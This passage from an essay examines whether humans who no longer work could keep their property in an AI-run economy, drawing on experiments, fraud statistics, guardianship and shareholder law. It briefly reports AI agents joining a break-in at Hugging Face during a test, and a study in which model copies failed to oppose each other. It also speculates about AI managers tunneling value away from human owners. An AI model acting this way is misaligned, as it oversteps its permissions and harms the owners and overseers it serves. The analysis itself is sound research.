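The players defeated only 25 of 1,107 thefts (about 2 percent) when the victim alone signaled by message that she would resist, but 337 of 571 (59 percent) when the bystander did too. A victim's appeal therefore achieved almost nothing unless the bystander also promised to resist, which bystanders did in only about a third of thefts. Similarly, Ruth's protests would matter mainly if they persuaded some AI owner to say that it would act.

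Conversation helped players resist more than a choice between two signals did. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, let players write freely to each other, and the rate of successful resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent. With the payoffs above, a leader facing that rate can expect only about 3.4 units from a theft, compared with 6 from leaving everyone alone. This is the most hopeful result for weak owners in any of these experiments. The players' messages presumably drew on shared ideas of fairness, and nobody knows whether an appeal from Ruth would persuade an AI agent as it persuaded another student.

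Cason and Mui found that replacing every player with a group changed neither how often leaders took from the other players nor how often those players resisted. This comparison is relevant because firms and governments make decisions in groups, which might be more calculating than individuals.

Ruth is worse off than the victims in these games, because a bystander needed the victim's help to stop the leader. If nobody needs Ruth's help, only bystanders can stop the robber, and the robber may offer each of them a share. Suppose stopping the leader took two bystanders, each challenging independently 30.2 percent of the time, the rate among players whose identity the leader couldn't trace. Both would challenge only about 9 percent of the time (0.302² ≈ 0.09).

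The victims also had the same abilities as the bystanders and could change places with them from one period to the next. A bystander could easily imagine being the victim, because she might have been one five minutes earlier. This is probably the biggest reason to expect AI agents to do less for Ruth than students did for each other.

### What people bring into the laboratory

Students bring ideas about property to these games, having been told all their lives not to steal. The economist Matthias Sutter and his coauthors ran experiments on theft with people from several countries. Participants from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, were less likely to steal at the start, and they put more of their resources into production. Those from countries with better political institutions were more willing to pay compulsory taxes to protect property.

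The security of property depended on the rules of the experiment as well as on people's habits. But if trust learned at home affects how much people steal from strangers in a laboratory, we can't tell from the results what AI agents without that background would do. The results may overstate how well property would survive among AI agents with no similar habits, or understate it if developers can train agents to respect property more consistently than people do.

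Law can create some of these habits. Fabbri (2024) compared villages covered by a land-rights reform with villages that weren't. Participants decided how much money to take from a stranger in another village, who had no way to respond. The stranger was therefore a weak owner in almost the same sense as Ruth. People in the villages with the reform took roughly 12 percent less.

This difference came from people who held land included in the reform and had easier access to the legal system. The result fits Assadi's prediction that owners will respect other people's property, though probably for another reason, because taking a stranger's money in a private experiment did not put participants' own land at risk. Experience with secure titles seems to have changed what people thought they should do, as well as what they had to fear.

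Giving AI agents property might therefore make them more careful with Ruth's, if they learn from experience as the villagers seem to have done. But a 12 percent reduction is modest, and strangers still lost something. Fabbri also warns that laboratory experiments on property, including those by Kimbrough and his colleagues, are too artificial to reveal much about behavior elsewhere.

### Laws written by AI agents

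In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) asked AI agents to write a constitution for an AI nation in a virtual world. In each of forty sessions, one language model played all the characters in an assembly, including an idealist, a libertarian and an expert on digital rights. In half of the sessions, it also played an authoritarian called the Hegemon. The characters proposed articles, commented on each other's ideas and voted on a final draft. Models from six families produced 627 clauses in total.

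The agents were generous to weak members of their own kind. The constitutions shared a small core of provisions, including protection against arbitrary termination, special safeguards for vulnerable agents and a guaranteed minimum of computing power. All forty prohibited "digital slavery". Under some clauses, agents would contribute part of their idle computing power to a common pool, much like a tax. One draft provided extra resources for agents with a limited ability to repair themselves, and another banned attempts to concentrate processing power under a single controller.

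Humans received much less attention. Only 13 of the 40 constitutions contained any provision about them, and only 33 of the 627 clauses mentioned them. Google's Gemini models wrote 18 of those clauses. Nine of the 13 constitutions came from the 20 sessions where humans could enter the virtual world, and four came from the 20 where they couldn't.

Even the equality clauses could leave Ruth out. One reads "No AI may be denied rights, resources, or participation on the basis of architecture" and goes on to list origin, purpose and learning style. This general rule protects an outdated AI agent very well, but it doesn't apply to humans. The characters arrived at this wording without needing to argue for robbing people.

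Ricaud and Galushko point out that their instructions presented humans as visitors to a world owned by AI agents and did not list them among those whose rights the assembly should consider. Some of the protections for AI agents, including those for vulnerable ones, also relate directly to the instructions. The same models would probably have mentioned human shareholders if they had been asked to write a law for an economy with eight billion of them. The result should therefore not be read as a forecast of how AI agents would treat human property, but it suggests that people who want AI agents to draft laws that protect humans should say so explicitly.

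The drafts are also weak on enforcement. Eighty-six clauses deal with ending an agent's existence, but only 18 specify who may do it. In a separate count, 27 clauses require due process or some kind of judgment without naming anyone to provide it. Only ten sessions produced provisions for compensating an agent or restoring what it had lost. If Ruth's title to a house were protected in this way, nobody would be allowed to take it arbitrarily, but she would not know where to complain if someone did.

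The agents had no computing power to give up, no vulnerable agent to rob and no risk of being robbed, so their votes for generous clauses can't show whether they would have kept the promises. Most of the clauses combine ideas from human constitutions with technical vocabulary. The equality clauses are closest to human law, which suggests that the agents' concern for weak members comes largely from human texts. Present models imitate a great deal of writing that treats stealing from the helpless as wrong, so later agents trained more by trial and error than on human writing might not show the same concern.

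The Hegemon's behavior is evidence on whether copies of one model would restrain each other. In two of the six families, the Hegemon, who was supposed to be the assembly's enemy, voted for every provision, and even its first proposals resembled those of the cooperative characters. These models failed to sustain a real opponent when they played every part. Grace's defense against a plot requires some agent to report it, and if copies agree this easily, there might be no agent who does. In the other families the Hegemon did vote against provisions, in one of them 94 percent of the time, so copies of a model don't always agree.

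*Artificial Leviathan* (2024) describes an early simulation in which language-model agents had more to fight over and competed to survive. They fought without restraint at first, then accepted an absolute ruler and lived more peacefully. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people would give up their freedom to a sovereign in exchange for safety, and the models were surely trained on text about him. Under this kind of peace, Ruth would depend on a single ruler, like the subjects of Olson's stationary bandit, rather than on a law that many owners shared.

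Events outside simulations also give some evidence about coordination. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. Large numbers of AI agents can already act together and enter other people's systems without permission, but these agents were not deciding whether to respect a weak owner's property rights in an economy where others might punish them for seizing the property.

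## Children, retirees and other owners who cannot defend themselves

A six-year-old who inherits a house can't guard it, vote or go on strike, yet she usually still owns it when she grows up. Millions of retired people live on shares and savings that younger and stronger people don't take from them. These cases suggest that having no force and no job isn't enough to make owners lose their property.

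These owners hold a great deal of wealth. In the United States, baby boomers, now 62 to 80 years old, hold about 51 percent of the nation's wealth (Novak 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). Generation X holds 26 percent and millennials 11 percent. Some boomers still work or run companies, so they are not all weak owners. But a 78-year-old with a brokerage account and no job is about as close to Ruth's situation as anyone alive today.

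### Owning without managing

An American giving shares to a child can name an adult as custodian. The child owns the shares immediately, but the custodian decides how to invest them. The custodian must use the shares for the child's benefit, keep them separate from their own money and keep records. The child takes control at an age set by state law, usually 18 or 21, and can then ask a court to make the custodian account for anything missing.

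In a trust, the trustee holds legal title to the property but owes the beneficiary a duty of loyalty, which courts enforce. If a driver injures a child and offers to settle, a court also often has to approve the amount, because a parent who is short of money might accept too little.

The law protects children partly by limiting what they can do. A child can back out of most contracts, so a salesman gains little by persuading a ten-year-old to sell her bicycle for a dollar. A similar rule could protect Ruth from AI sales agents that are better at persuasion than she is at resisting it. But it would also make honest firms reluctant to deal with her, since she could cancel any bargain.

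Most retirees manage their own money under the same law as everyone else. If an adult can no longer do so, a court can appoint a guardian, called a conservator in some states when the role covers only property. The guardian usually has to file an inventory of the assets, followed by regular accounts, and may have to post a bond that pays out if money disappears. The adult still owns her property but can lose the power to sell it, spend money or sign a contract.

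A well-meaning government of AI agents might favor guardianship for humans. Compared with an agent that can assess ten thousand investments in a second, every human might look unable to manage money. A legislature could then appoint AI guardians for all of them. A person would still own her house, but her guardian would decide whether to sell it.

### How often it fails

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles US consumer protection, reports to Congress every year on fraud against people aged 60 and over. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) describes the October 2026 report. Reported losses rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $3 billion in 2025. Most victims never report the fraud, so the FTC also estimates total losses, and its highest estimate is nine times its lowest.

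In the internet crime complaints covered by the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people over 60 lost more than any other age group. The National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud* adds figures from Justice Department cases. These sources count different things, and one victim may appear in more than one.

| Source of the figure | Period | Cases involving older adults | Losses |
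|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in the FTC's database | 2025 | About 123,000 reports of a loss | $3.0 billion |
| FTC estimates that include unreported fraud | 2025 | Not given | $13.3 to $119.5 billion |
| Complaints to the FBI | 2025 | 201,266 complaints | $7.7 billion |
| Justice Department cases | July 2025 to June 2026 | 711,353 victims | $4.8 billion |

Even the highest estimate of losses is small beside what older people own, so by this measure the property of people who can't fight is very safe. If American households hold around $170 trillion, close to the Federal Reserve's estimates for early 2025, the boomers' 51 percent comes to about $87 trillion. An annual loss of $119.5 billion would be about 0.14 percent of that wealth, or about 3.4 percent over a 25-year retirement.

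Some people lose far more than the average, though. According to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*, 6 percent of older adults' loss reports involved $100,000 or more, and these accounted for 70 percent of the money lost. The average loss in these 6,769 reports was roughly $310,000, which few retirees can earn back.

These losses are small today but could become large. Reported losses grew by about 38 percent a year between 2020 and 2025. If the highest estimate grew at that rate for another ten years while older people's wealth stayed constant, they would then be losing about 3.5 percent of it a year. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, and growth is unlikely to continue at the same rate.

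AI may already be contributing to the rise in older people's losses. In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, from people of all ages, with losses of $893 million. IBTimes UK notes that the FTC's figures don't show how much of the rise among older people is due to AI.

Savings seem to attract thieves more than weakness does. Older adults report losing money at lower rates than younger adults, but they lose more each time. The FTC suggested in December 2025 that the lower rate may be because older adults are better at avoiding a loss, or more inclined to report a scam that failed. If people in a future economy have nothing but savings, they may be attractive targets too.

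Outside help works when it arrives in time. The FBI contacted 10,143 targets of investment scams, and 77 percent of them hadn't realized they were being scammed. The Justice Department estimates that these contacts prevented $646 million in losses, according to the National Law Review. Ruth would need a similar warning from someone who understood the scam better than she did.

### Thieves whom the owner trusted

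The official figures mostly cover fraud by strangers, many of them abroad. About 45 percent of the Justice Department's cases involved international schemes. Assadi could take some comfort from this, because fraudsters abroad don't depend on American courts or invest their savings alongside their victims.

But strangers often succeed by posing as a bank, a government office or a friend. In 2024, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network analyzed a year of reports from banks about suspected exploitation of older customers. About four fifths concerned scams by strangers. The rest concerned theft by people the victim knew and trusted, and adult children were the most frequent suspects. Banks may miss much of this theft, since they can't easily tell whether a son using his mother's bank card is stealing from her or doing her shopping.

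Nobody knows how often guardians steal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found hundreds of allegations of abuse by guardians between 1990 and 2010 but could not determine how widespread it was. In twenty closed cases, guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people, but the auditors picked bad cases on purpose, so the figure can't be used to estimate what the average guardian takes. The auditors also tested how states screen guardians by applying under two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. Both met the requirements in all four states they tried, which shows how little some states checked.

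Parents can take from children too, sometimes legally. The child actor Jackie Coogan earned a fortune in the 1920s, and his mother and stepfather spent most of it. California law at the time gave a minor's earnings to the parents. In 1939 the state passed a law for setting aside part of a child performer's pay.

The AI agents that run Ruth's companies would be in much the same position as a guardian. They could pay themselves for unnecessary services or sell her factory cheaply to a firm they controlled, and the accounts might be too complicated for her to follow. Courts already struggle to read every guardian's accounts. AI auditors could read them all, but they would help Ruth only if they had a reason to report what they found.

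### Why anyone protects them

Hanson and Patel both compare humans in an AI economy with retirees. Assadi told Filan that he didn't want to rely too much on this comparison, because people have some very specific norms about the elderly. Most people love someone who is old, and almost everyone was once fed and housed by someone who is now old. An AI agent might have no such feelings, or only those its developers trained into it.

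Relatives also protect property out of self-interest. A daughter who expects to inherit her father's house has a reason to notice when a new friend persuades him to change his will. Ruth could try to give an AI agent the same motive by making it her heir. The agent would then have a reason to protect her property, but it would also gain from her death.

Older people also have votes. The US House of Representatives voted 414 to 2 in June 2026 to let some financial firms delay a transaction if they suspect exploitation, according to UA.News' *Americans aged 60+ report losing $3 billion to fraud*. In September the House voted 408 to 17 for tax relief for fraud victims. The need for the second bill shows that even a popular group gets help slowly, because under present law a victim who withdraws retirement savings and gives them to a scammer may still owe income tax on the withdrawal.

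Children can't vote, so votes can't explain why their property is safe. Adults' fear of being next doesn't explain it either, at least in the simplest sense, because no adult will be a child again. But parents do have to think about who would look after their children's money if they died, and they want custodians in general to be honest. A custodian also knows that the child will grow up and may hire a lawyer, whereas Ruth won't become more able to defend herself later.

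Someone severely disabled from birth is a better comparison for humans in an AI economy than a child is, because she won't become more able to defend her property when she grows up. She may never work, manage money or vote, but she can live for decades on a trust her parents left her. Any voter could become disabled or have a disabled child, which helps explain why the law provides for her. But the bank clerk who pays her rent from the trust need not think about this or care about her, because he follows the same procedure for every account. If AI agents inherited these procedures and had no particular reason to change them, they might go on paying her in the same way.

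### A game between generations

One reader of Patel's essay doubted his comparison with Americans who give up about a fifth of their income to support the old. The reader argued that AI agents wouldn't have to go into exile to escape such a tax, because they could challenge it in court and get the system changed legally. Workers today could also vote to abolish public pensions, but they don't, partly because they expect to need a pension themselves.

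Economists study this motive with overlapping-generations models, in which each generation works while the one before it is retired. Suppose each agent works for one year, earns 1 and pays 0.2 to the agents that have just retired. Next year it retires, and the new workers decide whether to pay it. They follow the rule that a retired agent gets a pension only if it paid for others' pensions when it worked. With a discount factor of 0.95, the pension is worth

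0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19

to an agent that is still working.

This is slightly less than the 0.2 it pays, so a purely selfish agent would do better to let the scheme collapse. Pensions can last if a unit is worth more to an agent with no wages than to one with wages, as it is for most people. They can also last if each generation earns more than the last and pays the same fraction of its earnings. Paying is then worthwhile if earnings grow by more than about 5.3 percent from one generation to the next (1/0.95).

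Now suppose AI workers also pay 0.01 each to support humans who no longer work. If the workers stop, each saves 0.01 at once. The only cost to them is that later workers might learn from their example and stop paying retired AI agents too. If this raises the chance of losing their own pensions by *r*, dropping the humans pays unless

r × 0.19 > 0.01

or *r* is greater than about 5.3 percentage points. So a fairly modest fear would be enough to protect humans. The next table shows how the required increase depends on what the workers expect. Each row changes one assumption.

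| Assumption changed | Value today of a worker's own pension | Dropping humans does not pay if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 5.3 points |
| Each generation earns 20% more than the last | 0.228 | 4.4 points |
| Humans cost each worker 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.53 points |
| The worker retires in thirty years, not one | 0.043 | 23 points |
| The worker has a 10% chance of ever retiring | 0.019 | 53 points |
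| The worker will never retire | 0 | No increase is enough |

The fourth row implies that an AI agent expecting to stop working next year has more reason to protect pensions than one expecting to work for thirty years. This is surprising because people often worry that agents will become obsolete quickly.

Supporting humans could also make AI agents' own pensions less secure. With humans included, each worker pays 0.21 for a pension worth 0.19 times the growth factor, so growth has to exceed about 10.5 percent for the scheme to be worthwhile. If growth were 8 percent, selfish AI workers would gain from a scheme that covered only AI agents and lose from one that also covered humans. They could then argue that they had to drop the humans to save the AI agents' pensions.

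Ruth's dividends, like a public pension, depend on workers choosing to support people who don't work. Each year the agents give part of what they produce to the owners, and an agent saving for its own old age hopes that its successors will do the same for it.

### Will AI agents grow old?

Assadi thinks every generation of AI agents would expect to become obsolete and so would want to protect owners who no longer work. He also told Filan that AI agents might want to stop working one day and enjoy their wealth, though he had no idea whether they would and didn't want the argument to depend on it.

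Filan doubted that developers would build AI agents that wanted to retire, since developers build agents to work. He thought people retire mainly because age makes them worse at their jobs. Assadi suggested that the prospect of retirement could make an agent work harder, as it does for startup founders who plan to get rich in ten years and then sail around the world. That incentive seems unlikely to matter much if developers can train an agent to work hard without a reward.

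Upgrades are a more serious problem. An AI agent may be able to improve itself as the economy changes and keep working forever, but a seventy-year-old can't upgrade her brain. Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade themselves too. Filan answered that developers could design AI agents to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains didn't evolve that way, and even a digital copy of a brain would keep the original's awkward design. He admitted that AI systems have so far been getting larger and more confusing, so they may be hard to upgrade too.

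If upgrading works perfectly, no agent becomes obsolete and the worker in the table never retires. If it works for only some agents, each one faces a chance of obsolescence, and whether the worker gains by dropping humans depends on how large that chance is. At 50 percent, the worker's own pension is worth 0.095, and the worker does not gain by dropping humans if *r* is above 10.5 points. An upgrade might also change an agent so much that its owner or a court would treat the result as a new agent with no claim to the old one's savings. Agents that worried about this would want strong property rights even if they never stopped working.

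Filan also raised the possibility of a final design, one that gets as much useful thinking as possible out of each atom of matter, though he called this an argument about the extreme limit. Assadi replied that much economic progress comes from better ways to organize people, such as how to run a large company, and that this could continue after basic science was finished. Tastes also change, even without progress. He gave the example of Silly Bandz, animal-shaped rubber bracelets that were popular when he was twelve. He suggested that the agents best at making them might not be the best at making whatever came next.

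The need to make a different bracelet is a weak reason to expect turnover. An agent with the best possible design could presumably learn to make the new one, just as factories now switch products without anyone confiscating the old owners' savings. Changes in how firms organize themselves are a better reason to expect some turnover, but an agent could adapt to many of those too.

The prospect of a final design would undermine pensions before that design arrived. Suppose everyone knows that generation 50 will be the last and will never retire. Its members have no selfish reason to pay pensions to generation 49, since nobody will ever pay them one. Generation 49 foresees this and has no reason to pay generation 48, and so on back to the start. The chain holds only if each generation thinks there is a good enough chance that another will replace it. Otherwise, the case for secure property would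 rest entirely on Assadi's other argument, that even agents with secure positions need workers and trading partners who may be afraid.

### Pensions for retired AI agents only

AI agents could agree with everything Assadi says about obsolescence and still leave Ruth out. In the game, workers pay a retired agent because it once paid for others. They could instead follow the rule "pay retired AI agents that once paid for retired AI agents". A worker that stopped paying humans would then still be following the rule, its own pension would be as safe as before, and *r* would be zero.

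When the United States created Social Security in 1935, for example, it left out farm workers and domestic servants, and brought most of them in only during the 1950s. The exclusion didn't make factory workers fear for their own pensions. But those farm workers had never had a pension to lose, and many could vote in later elections. Taking away a payment that humans already received would look more like breaking a promise, so *r* might be somewhat higher.

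Assadi's argument is stronger if AI agents differ greatly from one another. After many generations, a working agent may find the first AI agents as slow and useless as it finds humans. An old agent that supported a rule against humans would have to trust its successors to treat all AIs as one group. Retired agents might never die, so each generation of workers would have to support every earlier one. That cost would tempt the workers to exclude old agents, and they might start by cutting off the oldest.

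The law's wording would also matter. If it paid "retired AI agents" in one clause and "humans" in another, a legislature could delete the second clause without touching the first. If one clause covered every owner whose work the economy no longer needed, AI agents that wanted to exclude Ruth would have to rewrite the definition that protected their own retirement.

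## Minority shareholders

Ruth lives mainly on shares, which puts her in much the same position as small shareholders in large companies today. A woman with fifty shares in a carmaker can't enter its factories, draw on its bank account or give orders to its staff. She has a claim on paper, while other people control the assets and know far more about them. Unlike a guardian's ward, she can sell whenever she likes, but buyers who expect the managers to loot the company will pay her very little.

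In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means called this the separation of ownership from control. They estimated that managers controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to overrule them.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owners have little power over managers even without AI. Managers hold most of the legal powers and know what goes on inside the company. An investor with a little money in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them, so shareholders usually prevent only the worst abuses. Millidge expects owners to have even less power over AI agents, because the agents may be smarter and faster than humans and work in new industries that investors don't understand. Humans could then lose practical control of companies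 long before they lost most of the shares.

Small shareholders have had little control over companies for a century, yet many have done well. Something other than control must protect them, and that protection works much better in some countries than in others.

### Tunneling

In tunneling, the people who control a company divert its value to themselves. The word became popular in the Czech Republic in the 1990s, when people who controlled newly privatized companies emptied them as if through a tunnel.

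Suppose a shareholder owns 30 percent of a listed company, enough to choose its managers, and all of a private firm that sells it parts. The listed company pays $10 for parts that cost $8 elsewhere, so it overpays by $2 million on a million parts. The shareholder gains $2 million through the private firm and loses $600,000 through the 30 percent stake, coming out $1.4 million ahead at the other shareholders' expense. If Ruth owns a ten-thousandth of the listed company, she loses $200 and sees only a slightly lower profit.

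Tunneling is more tempting for a controller with a smaller stake. A controller with 60 percent of the shares would gain 40 cents per dollar tunneled, while one with 5 percent would gain 95 cents. AI agents that ran Ruth's company without owning any of its shares would gain the whole dollar if they owned the supplier. The controller with 30 percent could gain even by making the company buy machines it doesn't need, as long as the supplier's profit was more than 30 cents of each dollar spent.

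A controller can also have the company sell it new shares for less than they are worth. If a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and sells the controller another 100 for $1 each, every share is then worth $5.50. Lawyers call this dilution too, but here the controller takes value from the other owners.

*Tunneling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) points out that much of this is legal, even in rich countries with working courts. In one French case, a family that controlled a company had it rent a warehouse from another company that only the family owned. Minority shareholders sued, and the court sided with the family because the warehouse served a business purpose. The court showed little interest in whether the rent was fair. Ruth might lose a similar case against AI managers, who could presumably find a business purpose for almost anything.

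### How much controllers take

Bulgaria is an extreme case of how much controlling shareholders can take from minority shareholders. The state sold many companies at once in the 1990s, when the law hardly restrained controllers. Atanasov (2005), in *How Much Value Can Blockholders Tunnel?*, used the prices that bidders paid for controlling and minority stakes in the privatization auctions to estimate that controllers could take more than 85 percent of a company's value.

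In 2002, Bulgaria gave minority shareholders the right to take part in new share issues and better terms when a controlling shareholder bought them out. *How Does Law Affect Finance?* (Atanasov, Black and colleagues, 2010) compares companies at high and low risk of tunneling, in which controlling shareholders divert a company's wealth to themselves, before and after the change. Share prices at the high-risk companies rose relative to the others, and buyout prices roughly quadrupled relative to sales. The minority shareholders were no stronger than before, so this is some of the best evidence that law can protect weak owners. But the government that changed the law wanted foreign investment and European Union membership, and a government of AI agents might not want anything similar.

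In *Private Benefits of Control*, Dyck and Zingales (2004) measured the premium that buyers paid for control in 393 sales across 39 countries. They compared the price per share of a controlling block with the market price two days after the sale was announced. If a buyer pays $14 a share for half of a company and the other shares then trade at $10, the buyer has paid an extra 20 percent of the company's market value, presumably because it expects to get something that small shareholders won't. The premium averaged 14 percent, ranging from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil, and was one or two percent in the United States. It isn't an exact measure of theft, because part of it may reflect prestige or overpayment.

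By this measure, Ruth would do very well under American conditions and acceptably under average ones. Dyck and Zingales found that law mattered, but that newspaper circulation and tax enforcement seemed to matter more. A tax office that looks for hidden profits helps small shareholders even if that isn't its aim, because the state also loses its share when a controller moves profits out of the company. A government that depended on taxing AI-run companies might help Ruth for the same reason.

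The best-known comparison of shareholder laws is less reliable. *Law and Finance* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 1998) scored shareholder rights in 49 countries from 0 to 6. Countries with English common law averaged 4, and those with French civil law averaged 2.33. Related work by the same economists found smaller stock markets where protection was weaker. But *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (Spamann, 2010) rechecked the laws and corrected the scores of 33 of 46 countries. The corrected scores correlated only weakly with the original ones.

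Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) tested this more directly in *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*. They asked lawyers in 72 countries about a hypothetical shareholder who owns 60 percent of one company and 90 percent of another that sells it trucks. He gains 30 cents for every dollar the first company overpays. Stock markets were larger in countries where the law made such a deal harder to push through or easier to challenge. But rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, so I trust the Bulgarian before-and-after comparison more than any ranking of countries.

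In China, small shareholders could see the tunneling in the published accounts. Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010), in *Tunneling through Intercorporate Loans*, studied how hundreds of listed companies lent money to their controllers between 1996 and 2006, often without getting it back. The loans appeared under "other receivables", which averaged roughly 8 percent of total assets, and the companies with the largest balances later did worse. Regulators tried for years to stop the practice, but it declined sharply only when the government set an end-of-2006 deadline and threatened those responsible with serious penalties.

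### Delaware's new rules

Most large American companies have their legal home in Delaware. Its courts traditionally gave deals between a company and its controlling shareholder intense scrutiny under a standard called "entire fairness", as Redburn, Ginsburg and Friedmann (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions*. In March 2025, the state made such deals easier to defend. According to Sidley's *Strayed from the Path*, shareholders can no longer win damages or block most of these deals if either of two groups has properly approved them:

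- directors with no stake in the deal, acting in good faith and without gross negligence, or
- shareholders with no stake in it, voting freely and with the relevant facts.

A controller who wants to buy out the other shareholders and take the company private still needs both approvals.

Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* notes that the law also applies to deals made before it passed, unless a suit was pending by February 17, 2025. A Clearway Energy shareholder, who was challenging the company's $117 million purchase from its controller, argued that applying the law to past deals destroyed existing claims. In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended it for the state, says legislators acted amid concern that companies would move elsewhere and take their fees with them. A small shareholder who dislikes the new rules, by contrast,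 can only sell. AI-run companies could put the same pressure on any government that wanted their business.

The shareholder with 30 percent in the example might not count as a controller now. Legal 500's *Delaware's New Safe Harbor Statute* (2026) explains that a controller must have a majority of the votes, a right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus further powers over the company. In October 2026, a judge applied this definition to an investor with about 29.4 percent of R1 RCM. The investor qualified because it had a contractual right to nominate most of the directors and the company had promised to help elect them.

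Shareholders have lost some cases under the new law. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* reports that a judge dismissed a suit against "highly dilutive" borrowing that would hand the student lender MPower Financing to two hedge funds. But judges have also refused to let boards rely on a formal approval alone. In August 2026, a court considered claims that the chief executive of Whole Earth Brands had leaked a valuation of $9.73 a share to his family's investment firm when the market price was $3.84. His father's company later bought Whole Earth for $4.875 a share. Sidley reports that the court let claims against the former chief executive and the executive chairman continue, because the board had allegedly given the former chief executive confidential papers after discovering the leak, but dismissed the claims against the five outside directors.

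The dispute at Cloudflare, an internet company, was larger. Its two founders held 50.3 percent of the votes in June 2026 and were on course to lose their majority by December. A committee of directors approved a plan that would let the founders sell shares while keeping control. An expert for the other shareholders valued the benefit to the founders at more than $4 billion. According to National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare*, at most 17.7 percent of the votes outside the founders' group supported the parts of the plan put to a vote. The committee had met eighteen times, but its banker's notes mentioned a need to "figure out the narrative", and one member had asked an AI chatbot only about the benefits of founder control. The judge halted the plan in October, finding that the committee had probably not acted in good faith. Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme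 Court has been asked to clarify what good faith requires.

### Courts, disclosure and suits when AI agents run the company

The Cloudflare judge inferred what the directors believed from their messages, their advisers' notes and their behavior. If AI directors kept complete logs, a court could learn much more. But copies of one model might all favor the controller's plan without exchanging a message. Delaware's judges test a director's independence by looking at jobs, fees and friendships, and those tests don't fit a committee that runs on the same model as the chief executive. Even a good test would help Ruth only if whoever ran the court wanted to apply it.

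Disclosure has a similar limit, since Chinese shareholders could read about the loans but couldn't stop them. American shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records, but Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Scope And Forum Restrictions On Section 220 Production* (2026) explains that they usually get only formal board papers and must show a "compelling need" for more. An AI adviser could help Ruth compare millions of prices and notice that her company overpays for parts, but she would still need someone able to stop the overpayment.

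Collective suits let small shareholders act on what they find. Ruth wouldn't spend $1 million on lawyers to recover $200, but a lawyer or a pension fund can sue on behalf of everyone who lost money. Ten suits challenge a plan at Meta that would let Mark Zuckerberg, who controls about 61 percent of the votes, sell shares without losing control. The lead plaintiffs include CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme*. AI lawyers might make such suits much cheaper. A legislature could still make them useless without taking anyone's shares, for example by requiring a large deposit before a court would block a deal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) raises this worry about bonds that Delaware courts may demand from shareholders.

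### Controllers who need more money

A controller who expects to sell more shares has a reason not to rob the present owners, because new investors will pay less if they expect the same treatment. Meta agreed not to issue its new non-voting shares before the trial in April 2027. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that this delays a $60 billion share sale meant to help fund Meta's spending on AI. Meta's need for money didn't protect shareholders by itself, since it took a lawsuit to pause the plan, but it makes a long dispute expensive.

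Suppose the controller with 30 percent can divert $10 million once and gain $7 million. Investors then lose trust, and the worse terms on new shares cost existing owners $2 million a year. The controller's share of this is $600,000 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth $11.4 million today, which is more than the $7 million gain, so the controller does better not to divert the money. The table changes one assumption at a time.

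| Assumption changed | Controller's gain | Controller's later loss, in today's terms | Does it hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 million | $11.4 million | Yes |
| The controller owns 60% | $4 million | $22.8 million | Yes |
| The company needs outside money for only five more years | $7 million | $2.6 million | No |
| New investors react half as strongly | $7 million | $5.7 million | No |
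| The company finances itself | $7 million | 0 | No |

Millidge gives a reason to expect the outcome in the last row. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for the rest of their empires out of profits, and successful websites later grew on very little outside capital. AI-run companies might also grow without much outside money. But Meta's share sale shows that even a very profitable company may want outside money for chips and data centers, so minority shareholders could stay protected for longer than Millidge's examples imply.

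If AI-run companies raised that money from other AI agents, those investors would care about Ruth's treatment only if they thought it predicted how they would be treated themselves. A company could reassure them with a separate class of shares or a contract that limited what its managers could do to them. Venture capital funds already get such rights, which ordinary shareholders lack. The managers could then tunnel from human shareholders while treating every investor they wanted money from well.

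Ruth would be safer holding the same shares as large AI investors, because an inflated bill for parts would cost those investors money too, and they could afford to fight it. But a controller might buy their consent with a side deal. According to the complaint in the Whole Earth case, the executive chairman got a $1.4 million consulting agreement on the day the board approved the sale.

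## Groups that lost their military or economic weight

Retirees and small shareholders live under governments that still depend on working people, so their safety isn't evidence of what happens to owners nobody depends on. Some groups in the past lost the soldiers, work or political influence that had kept their property safe, and others met far stronger neighbors.

Guive Assadi takes some comfort from this history. He argues that conquerors rarely took everything, and that those who did mostly acted from ideology or shared no legal system with the people they robbed. He told Filan that Spain made nobles of the Aztec royal family because it could govern Mexico more easily through people everyone already obeyed. He also cites the Mongols, who considered killing the Chinese they had conquered and turning the fields into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers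 instead.

These examples give Ruth little reason to think her property is safe. Spain wanted the nobles' authority, and the Mongols wanted what the farmers produced. Yelü could warn that the Mongols would lose revenue without the farmers, but nobody could make that argument for Ruth, because her companies would produce as much without her.

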